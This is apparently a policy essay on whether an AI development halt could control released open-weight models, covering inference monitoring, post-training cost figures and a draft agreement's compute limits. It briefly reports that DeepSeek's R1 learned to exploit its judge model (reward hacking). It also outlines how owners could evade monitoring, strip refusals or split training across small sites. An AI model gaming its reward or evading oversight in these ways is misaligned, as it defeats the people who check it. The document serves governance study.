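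More chips help most with separate attempts, because each group of chips can work on its own. They do less to speed up one long chain of reasoning, since the model has to write each token before it can start on the next. Someone with a few chips can therefore make many separate attempts if they can wait a long time, but anyone who wants thousands of attempts within days has to own or rent a large cluster. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

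Barnett concludes that if a dangerous amount of inference scaling takes a lot of computing power, it may be possible only on large clusters that a halt would already monitor. Nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous, and the amount needed for any given result keeps falling. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4 from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, while the model wrote 30% fewer tokens. A halt that banned such training would slow the decline in the computing power needed. If the training continued in secret, 16 chips would be able to do more every year.

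### How a government could control inference

Barnett argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. They would either check that chips run only approved models or look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons.

To find the machines that could run released models, a government can ask Nvidia and its distributors who bought their chips. This works for large customers and recent sales, but it misses smuggled and resold chips. A big data centre is hard to hide, but eight H100s could sit in any office building. The number of chips to find is also growing quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year.

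A halt could allow clusters to run only approved models. To check this, an inspector could keep a random sample of a cluster's requests and answers, put the same requests to an approved model on a trusted machine, and see whether the answers matched. Released models make this easier, because the inspector can download the same weights. But the inspector must know that the sample was drawn from everything the chips did, or the owner could run an approved model most of the time and a banned one otherwise. Thousands of people adapt released models, and each new version would need approval.

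**Detecting forbidden work.** Outside measurements, such as power use, may show whether chips are training a model or running one, but they can't show what a user is asking about. To find that out, a person or a program has to read the requests, as AI companies' filters already do for their own services. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a weapon can ask the same question, so the monitor would also need to know who was asking.

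Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded these tools in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, when most of them didn't exist in working form. They rated a tool "high" if it faced no technological hurdle, "medium" if it still needed significant effort, and "low" if it had no working prototype. The last column below adds the main difficulty each tool faces with released models.

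| Method | Readiness in 2025 | Difficulty with released models |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Misses smuggled and resold chips |
| Inspect and monitor data centres | High | Does not reach small private clusters |
| Move AI chips into declared data centres | Medium | Small owners must hand over their machines |
| Make chips report their own location | Low | Helps mainly with new chips |
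| Build monitoring into chips | Low | Helps mainly with new chips |
| Monitor with software | Low | The owner may be able to disable or deceive it |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low | Far too many machines and owners |

The methods that are ready work on large data centres, but those that would reach a private server or a gaming computer are not ready. Barnett's 2026 paper suggests modest progress since then. It cites three 2025 papers on monitoring what chips run, and describes chip monitoring as prototypes and demonstrations that could not yet withstand an attack by a state. Even a finished mechanism would take years to spread, because people would keep using the chips they already had.

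The other possibility is to build the control into the model itself. Mistral trained Large 4 to refuse malicious requests about hacking, and says the model refuses 96.6% of them. These refusals stop people who use the model as released, but the people they are meant to restrain can remove them by training their own copies further.

### Is control worth its cost for today's models?

The strongest case for control comes from cybersecurity. On CyberGym-E2E, a test in which a model must find, reproduce and fix real bugs in widely used software, Stanciuc lists four open-weight models with scores between 74% and 79%. Tom's Hardware lists two of the strongest closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at 0% and 1%, and notes that they declined some of the tasks. Open models trail closed ones in cyber skills, but an ordinary attacker cannot use the full skills of a closed model that refuses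 to help, and so may get more out of an open one. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Controlling inference would keep these models from careless and casual attackers, but also from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used one to analyse the July break-in. A competent attacker could still hide eight chips or make do with a $12,300 Mac, so controls would probably stop more defenders than serious attackers from using the models.

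Monitoring would place a heavy burden on everyone else. Any system that samples or reads requests would remove the privacy that draws many businesses to open-weight models. Home users have other reasons to run models themselves. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, a review of a Mac that cost more than €16,000, points out that users of online models pay for every query and depend on services that can change overnight. Effective monitoring of laptops and gaming computers would let a government see or restrict what people do on their own machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis hope that consumer computers would be exempt from a halt. They would give up the exemption only if sufficiently advanced models had spread, or if dangerous work needed very little computing power. They also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

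A narrower control, on the companies that host large models, would cost much less. Most people have no financial reason to run a large model themselves. Lautier reports that Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output from Large 4. If the 512-gigabyte Mac wrote 15 tokens per second all year, it would produce about 470 million tokens, worth about $1,000 at that price. The machine costs many times that. So anyone who needs a lot of output will normally buy it from a company with a data centre, and a government could require that company to know its customers and refuse dangerous requests. Mistral's licence already requires anyone who sells access to the model to make an agreement with Mistral, so Mistral should know who the lawful hosts are.

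Rules for hosts would not cover people who run models privately, including criminals who do so to avoid the rules. This gap is probably tolerable with models of today's capability, because the harm one criminal group can do is limited by the model's skill and the few chips the group owns, and police can investigate it as they do other crimes. Scher and colleagues and Barnett accept this gap in their proposals. The judgement would change for a model that could help a small group kill thousands of people, because a single hidden server would be enough, and the methods for finding that server are the least ready of all.

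## How far can a released model be improved without another large training run?

Whether it remains acceptable for private owners to have today's models also depends on how much they can improve them. An owner can train a model on example answers or a stronger model's output, reward it for good answers, or build better software around it. These methods usually cost a small fraction of what pre-training costs. How much they add depends on how strong the released base model is and how much of this work the developer did before publishing it.

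### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make good example answers to a set of questions more likely. It uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, on far less text. It is a good way to change how a model uses what it knows, for instance to make it follow instructions or write out its reasoning, but a poorer way to add knowledge, because models pick up most of their core knowledge in pre-training (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

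DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, gives a rough idea of how much computation it takes to improve an existing model. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3. For one stage of the training, it assembled about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, and V3 has 37 billion active weights, so two or three passes over the examples would take 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the computation used to pre-train V3.

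Epoch AI concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. But the fine-tuning requires examples of such reasoning, and most of DeepSeek's came from a version of the model that the company had already improved by reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding good answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's own attempts, but no example answers. At each step of the first stage, DeepSeek had the model answer 32 questions 16 times each. A program checked mathematics answers against the known solution and ran tests on computer code. It then took each answer's score, subtracted the average score of the 16 answers to that question, and divided the result by the standard deviation of those 16 scores, which measures how much they vary.

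Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.7 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. The training program makes answers with positive numbers more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

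This stage produced R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without anyone showing it how to reason. Its answers grew longer during training, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often, because answers in which it checked its own work were more often right.

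The method depends on reliable checking. Nobody can write a simple program that marks essays, so for open-ended tasks DeepSeek used another model as the judge. R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws and get high scores with worse answers, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore limited training with the judge to a few hundred steps.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to help write the first examples for R1, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The table compares the finished R1 with the version of V3 that DeepSeek had released a month earlier, and with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. All the scores come from Guo and colleagues.

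| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Contest programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
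| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

R1's large gains over V3 are in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. R1 was only slightly better than V3 at recalling obscure facts and stayed far behind o1. The gain on real software was also modest. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take a long time to run. On a test of following formatting instructions, R1 scored slightly lower than V3, at 83.3% compared with 86.1%.

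Test questions in V3's training data can't explain most of the improvement. On the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, which took place after that data ended, the score rose from 43.2% to 78.8%. Some of the other questions may have been in the data, and DeepSeek admits that its filters could have missed reworded copies.

The added training for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used for V3. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero and about 80 more hours to make R1, plus another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. The cost figure, DeepSeek's first for R1, appeared in a peer-reviewed article in Nature, according to CTV News.

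Before DeepSeek published these training figures, Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the operations in V3's pre-training, and cost about $1 million. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers DeepSeek generated at each step. It used 65,536, a number from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was the estimate's biggest uncertainty. The true number was 512. With that number and the actual number of steps, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pre-training.

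The same stage took nearly 4% as much chip time as V3's pre-training. The difference is probably because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, while the chips wait for data from memory. The formula also assumes that answers averaged 4,000 tokens, so the real number of operations may be a few times higher. Even so, R1 looks like a much smaller run to an inspector who counts operations than to one who counts chips and hours.

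The $294,000 leaves out salaries and experiments, including trials on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. These costs can be large. Epoch AI found that at three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used less than half of the computing power that went to research and development. But DeepSeek published its method, so a group that follows it can skip much of the experimenting.

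### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by fine-tuning released base models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on the same 800,000 examples. The fine-tuning computation for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model comes to roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Guo and colleagues report that each of the six models outperformed the ordinary chat version of its base.

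Alibaba and Meta did not have to agree, and they had not built these bases with R1's method in mind. A new training method can improve any suitable base that is already public, even if its developer has moved on, and this would still be true during a halt.

Some observers suspected that R1 owed its ability to distillation from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained V3 on their output, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Scientific American in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure whether R1 had relied on distillation. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that reinforcement learning alone was probably enough. If R1 had needed a stronger teacher, closed companies could have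 slowed such projects by restricting access to their models' outputs. Since it probably didn't, restricting access offers only partial protection.

Distillation can quickly bring a student model closer to its teacher, though it is unlikely to take the student far past it. During a halt, the best closed models would still be in service, and their customers could use them as teachers. Released models could then move closer to the closed ones even if nobody trained a better model. Companies can make this harder by hiding the step-by-step reasoning behind each answer. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI keeps this reasoning secret because it is valuable for fine-tuning.

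### Better software around the model, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A model by itself only produces text. Software around it, often called scaffolding or a harness, can let it search the web, run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. This takes no training, although training a model with its tools helps it use them better. The gains vary widely between tasks.

OpenAI's researchers tried tools, reinforcement learning and distillation together on gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time but could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They worked on a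 copy that no longer refused requests, and used the same reinforcement learning system as for OpenAI's own products.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on questions from several scientific datasets and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it a command line and a browser and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden code. They blocked websites that published the solutions.

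OpenAI's researchers compared the biology results with those of the company's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They compared the hacking results only with o3's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger protections. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

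The trained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it could browse. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

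Training barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In a simulated computer network, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model failed every task unless it got hints. The model left the browser unused 74% of the time, and browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time.

The researchers then tried other ways to raise the hacking scores. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by an unreleased forerunner of o3, in effect distilling a stronger model. They also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live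 system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains to the training gpt-oss had already received. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on the relevant skills. DeepSeek, by contrast, had used only about 5,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3's post-training before release, so others could still improve it a great deal with little compute. The more thoroughly a developer trains a model before publishing it, the less others can improve it with the methods available at the time.

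OpenAI's safety advisers concluded from this evidence that the model did not reach the High level even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was judging its own release and wanted to publish it. Its researchers also list reasons why a determined attacker might do better, including the small datasets and simple tools they used themselves. They did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

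Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that people can undo the safeguards built into any released model.

OpenAI removed about half of the biology-related text from some of gpt-oss's pre-training data. The model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on all of that text, and the researchers inferred that an attacker might gain little quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing text. In a later review of studies up to early 2026, however, Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked better for other teams. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to leave a lasting gap, while filtering out a narrow topic often doesn't. What a base model learned in pre-training therefore limits what someone can get out of it later with little further training, though how much depends on what was filtered out.

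### Composer, a product built on Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, released a programming model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that the model was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. This became known only after Moonshot's staff examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

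Cursor began with more pre-training, mostly on computer code, to deepen the model's knowledge. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in the same software that its customers use, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). This training rewarded correct code, good communication and speed on easy tasks. The model also learned to summarise its own work so that it could continue with jobs too long to fit in its memory.

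Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, compared with 44.2 for Cursor's previous model, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It cost a tenth as much per token as Opus 4.6. These scores don't separate what Cursor added from what Kimi K2.5 could already do. Composer 2 also has an advantage on this test because it was trained inside Cursor's software.

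Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May on the same base, trained on 25 times as many artificially created tasks. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs in several programming languages, up from Composer 2's 73.7%. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it matched those two closed models on that test and on CursorBench, for less than a dollar per task. An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, ranked it third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So a company without a frontier base of its own roughly matched the leading closed models in one field by starting from weights that anyone can download.

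This took Cursor a lot of computation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation in Composer 2 came from the base model, The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%. Epoch AI estimates that the base, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Cursor counted computation the way Epoch AI does, it added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to make Composer 2 and about 3.3 × 10^25 to make Composer 2.5. The larger figure is eleven times the computation used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

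### What became of the 2023 estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results for techniques such as tools, better prompts and choosing among several answers. It expressed the benefit of each technique as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of five means that a model with the technique does as well as one trained with five times the computation without it. Most of the techniques had a gain above five and some above twenty, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

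R1 is evidence that such gains can be large. The gpt-oss study shows that they are smaller when the developer has already used the techniques, so factors of five or twenty from 2023 are not reliable estimates for a model published today. The factors also don't simply multiply, because several of the techniques correct the same mistakes.

The cost estimate still holds for some techniques but not others. A single round of fine-tuning like the one for R1 still costs well under 1% of what it cost to train the base model. But R1's whole post-training took about 5% of V3's chip time, and Cursor spent several times as much as its base model had cost. Davidson and colleagues also warned that governments would struggle to control these techniques because so many people could apply them, which remains true of the cheap ones.

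### Does the base set a ceiling?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right. If the model gives 16 answers to a question and all are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one only about 1.6% of the time, so most of the chip time spent on that problem is wasted. A stronger base model succeeds more often at the start and learns faster. For this reason, Epoch AI says that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good base model such as V3.

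Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned higher rewards at the end of reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. One way to tell is to ask the same question many times, before and after training, and track both the best answer and the average. If the average improves while the best answer stays the same, the model could already solve the problem and has only learned to do so more often. Several studies have found this pattern. When Cursor trained Composer 2, however, both improved, and the company concluded that its model had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This is one company's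 result, in one field, after heavy extra pre-training, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable.

There are limits to how far a released model can be improved without another large training run. R1 gained little factual knowledge from further training, and gpt-oss gained little hacking ability even with a budget that few attackers could match. Cursor got further with Kimi K2.5 by using more computation than the model's original training had, but still decided not to keep building on it. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation, and that it expected "a major leap in model capability". It would have had little reason to do this if it believed that further work on a released model could reach the same level.

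The strongest argument against relying on a ceiling is that nobody can predict how much the next method will add. R1 came out a month after V3 and doubled its score in contest mathematics, with $294,000 of added training on the same base. Better methods could keep improving results from the same base and the same chips, which is why draft halt agreements also restrict research. R1's method brought the largest gains on tasks that a program can check, which include much of programming and computer security.

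### Would limits on large runs catch post-training?

The largest post-training runs are now big enough that anyone looking for large training runs would find them. The table compares the four cases with the original training of each base model, and shows how long each case would take on the sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would let a private owner keep.

| Training added to a released base | Compared with the base's own training | Time on sixteen H100s |
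|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 800,000 examples | under 0.1% | about a week |
| All the added training for DeepSeek-R1 | about 5% | just over a year |
| Composer 2 | about 300% | at least 35 years |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | at least 65 years |

The time for fine-tuning assumes that the chips reach a quarter of their top speed, about what DeepSeek achieved in pre-training. The time for R1 is based on the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, and the times for Composer assume top speed. Sixteen H100s would probably not have enough memory to train models of this size without special techniques, so the times show only the scale of the work.

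Cursor's training for Composer 2 would have taken 10,000 H100s about three weeks at top speed, and much longer in practice. Intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. Companies that train on this scale are also easy for governments to influence. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

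A private owner with a few chips can fine-tune a released model within days or weeks, and an inspector looking for large clusters would never notice. The gpt-oss results suggest fine-tuning adds little to a well-trained model unless the owner has a much stronger teacher model or a new method.

A training run like R1's would be hard to police. A private owner with sixteen chips would need a year to do it, but DeepSeek took only about twelve days with 512. A cluster that size is a twentieth of what intelligence services could probably track, and anyone could have rented the chip time for less than $300,000.

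## What do halt proposals forbid, and would limits on improving released models hold?

If people may keep released models during a halt, governments have to decide how much further anyone may train them. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^23 FLOP in the draft agreement they published in November 2025. That is less than a hundredth of the computation Cursor used for Composer 2, but about ten times what DeepSeek's added training for R1 probably took, so the limit would forbid projects like Cursor's and allow ones like DeepSeek's. How well it works depends on whether anyone could detect training runs above the limit and how much people learn to do with runs below it.

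### What the draft agreement would forbid

Under the draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. For a larger run, a developer would have to notify a new international body beforehand, hand over the training code and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

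| Size of run (FLOP) | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Report and approval for all training | 7.3 to 73 days |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Post-training banned, new training needs approval | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 | All training banned | More than 2 years |

Scher and colleagues calculated the 7.3 days and the two years by assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half their top speed. The 73 days follow from the same assumptions. The technical body could make exceptions to the top limit for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

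The agreement would require owners of more than sixteen H100-equivalents to place them in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the agreement compares a group of sixteen to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task over any network. Owners of smaller groups could keep them at home or in the office, as long as they did not combine them or use them for banned training.

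Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into training them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the computation limit at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and they don't expect models trained with that much computation to be dangerous with current methods. They call all of their numbers best guesses.

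### The rule for models that already exist

The draft counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, even if it would normally be pre-training. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 began with more pre-training on computer code, and this rule would put that stage under the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit too. Without the rule, a developer could take a base model already trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, add another 10^24, and claim to have stayed within the limit for new models.

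According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. The draft therefore lets people use these models but restricts large modifications to them. The rule depends on when a developer made the model, whether or not its weights are public, so OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to stop most work on their closed models.

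The rule would not cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and every other process that adjusts the weights, but not writing better prompts or better software around the model. The rule also would not cover distillation into a new model, whose developer would have up to 10^24 FLOP to work with, ten times the allowance for continuing to train the teacher. Inspectors would still have to approve such a run, and they could refuse to put distillation on the list of permitted methods.

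### How other plans treat released models

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues compared several plans for a halt and separated three things a government might restrict: training, post-training and inference. Most of the plans concentrate on training. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Developers would need licences for models above certain compute thresholds and could not build systems that improve themselves. *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 plan, proposes building compute limits into chips and placing heavier legal liability on developers whose systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In their short accounts of these two plans, Barnett and colleagues mention no rule for models released before the limits began.

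A licence requirement for large training runs would cover something like Composer 2 if the law counted post-training separately, but not if it counted only the base model's original training. Courts can hold a company liable for the model it sells, but the person who altered a downloaded copy is harder to find.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. They would also protect model weights from theft, but this does nothing about weights that are already public. Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. That would stop the supply of computing power from growing, but it would not remove released models or the chips that run them.

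Barnett and colleagues' own plan for a late emergency halt comes closest to the later draft agreement. It allows for limits on the post-training and inference of existing models if they pose a risk. They conclude that most of the plans would require governments to restrict open releases, because models that had spread widely might be impossible to control.

### Could anyone exceed the post-training limit unnoticed?

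A private owner with sixteen H100s could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in under two and a half months. Reaching 10^24 would take two years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical", and they rely on that delay to discourage people from training banned models at home. The delay does not protect the post-training limit, because an owner would reach that legal limit long before running out of computing power.

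The computation is also cheap. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, a run at the limit of 10^23 FLOP costs about $56,000, which a small company could afford. Inspectors would be watching the data centres during a halt, so a violator could not rent chips openly and would have to own them or find a dishonest supplier.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track a group of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A hidden group of 100 H100s, which the draft would forbid, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues also expect help from sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. These methods are more likely to uncover an organisation with dozens of employees than two people with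 a server.

Memory makes the violator's task harder. During training, chips have to store both the weights and the adjustments they are calculating for each one, so training all of a large model takes several times as much memory as running it. Sixteen H100s have little memory to spare when running a trillion-weight model at 8 bits, so their owner would have to train a smaller model or only part of a large one.

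The fine-tuning stage of DeepSeek's R1 would not need to be reported, and all of R1's added training probably came to around 10^22 FLOP, near the threshold for reporting. Composer 2 used about 170 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Composer 2.5 about 330 times. The best argument for the limit is that the runs that made a released base model match leading closed models in one field are so large that they are the easiest to find.

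The result also depends on whether inspectors count operations, as the draft does, or chip-hours. Someone who knew only R1's 147,000 chip-hours, and assumed that the chips ran at an H100's full speed, would estimate 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the limit. Intelligence officers outside a data centre cannot check the code, so they would sometimes accuse people of breaking a limit they had kept.

The draft's limits apply to each training run separately, and it has no rule for adding up runs that different people perform on the same model. A released model could therefore go through many runs, each too small to report, and end up with more added training than the draft permits in a single run. Inspectors could argue that a planned series counts as one run, but that would not work for strangers who each improve the last person's version and publish the result. Hobbyists already share models in this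 way.

Governments could close the gap by setting a single limit on the total training a model receives after release. They would need a record of each model's training history, but the weights don't show who trained them or for how long. The rule would be useful mainly against companies, which keep records and employ people who can testify.

### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed limit

A fixed FLOP limit restricts AI development less each year if people learn to get more out of each operation. Barnett gives estimates of this progress that range from 3 to 60 times a year. After three years, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 27 times less at the lower rate and 216,000 times less at the higher rate. The table shows how quickly sixteen H100s could then do the work, at the speed the draft assumes.

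| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | Time on sixteen H100s | FLOP needed at 60× a year | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 12 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

Progress also raises what a legal training run can achieve. At the lower rate, a run just under 10^24 FLOP in three years' time would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP now, between four and five times the computation used for Kimi K2.5. At the higher rate, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 400 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, so the limit would no longer restrict anyone.

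The higher rate can't have held for long. According to MIRI, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP. If the computation needed to match it had fallen sixtyfold every year, someone could have trained its equal in early 2026 on one H100 in about half a day. But Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that models trained with 10^22 FLOP, more than two hundred times what that run would have used, still appeared innocuous. The estimate of 60 may describe a burst of progress or a particular kind of task. Even the estimate of 3, which Scher and colleagues use, would after three years let a private owner do in a month what now takes two years.

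Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. They worry most about a new method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because governments would have little warning. Such a method would help released models most, since anyone with a modest number of chips could apply it to them.

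### Training spread over many small sites

The limit of sixteen chips assumes that each site works alone. In distributed training, many sites train a single model together over ordinary networks. The chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so slow connections leave them idle. Newer methods train a separate copy at each site for a while and then combine the copies, which requires much less communication. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups published further work on such methods in 2026.

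By a rough calculation that ignores communication delays, two sites with sixteen H100s each could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and six sites could complete one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Matching the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in a year would take about a thousand sites, with chips worth around $500 million in total. Communication delays would raise these numbers. A determined group could therefore use distributed training to go somewhat past the draft's limits long before anyone could use it to go past the frontier.

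Reinforcement learning on a released base probably suits this approach better than pre-training does, because separate sites can generate the model's answers independently.

Under the draft, chips that work together count as one group wherever they are, so such a network would be illegal. Barnett discusses how a government could find or prevent one. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic patterns, though he thinks competent adversaries might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could look for the people involved. Governments could also cap the memory of an unmonitored group of chips, because with the usual methods each site has to hold the whole model while it trains.

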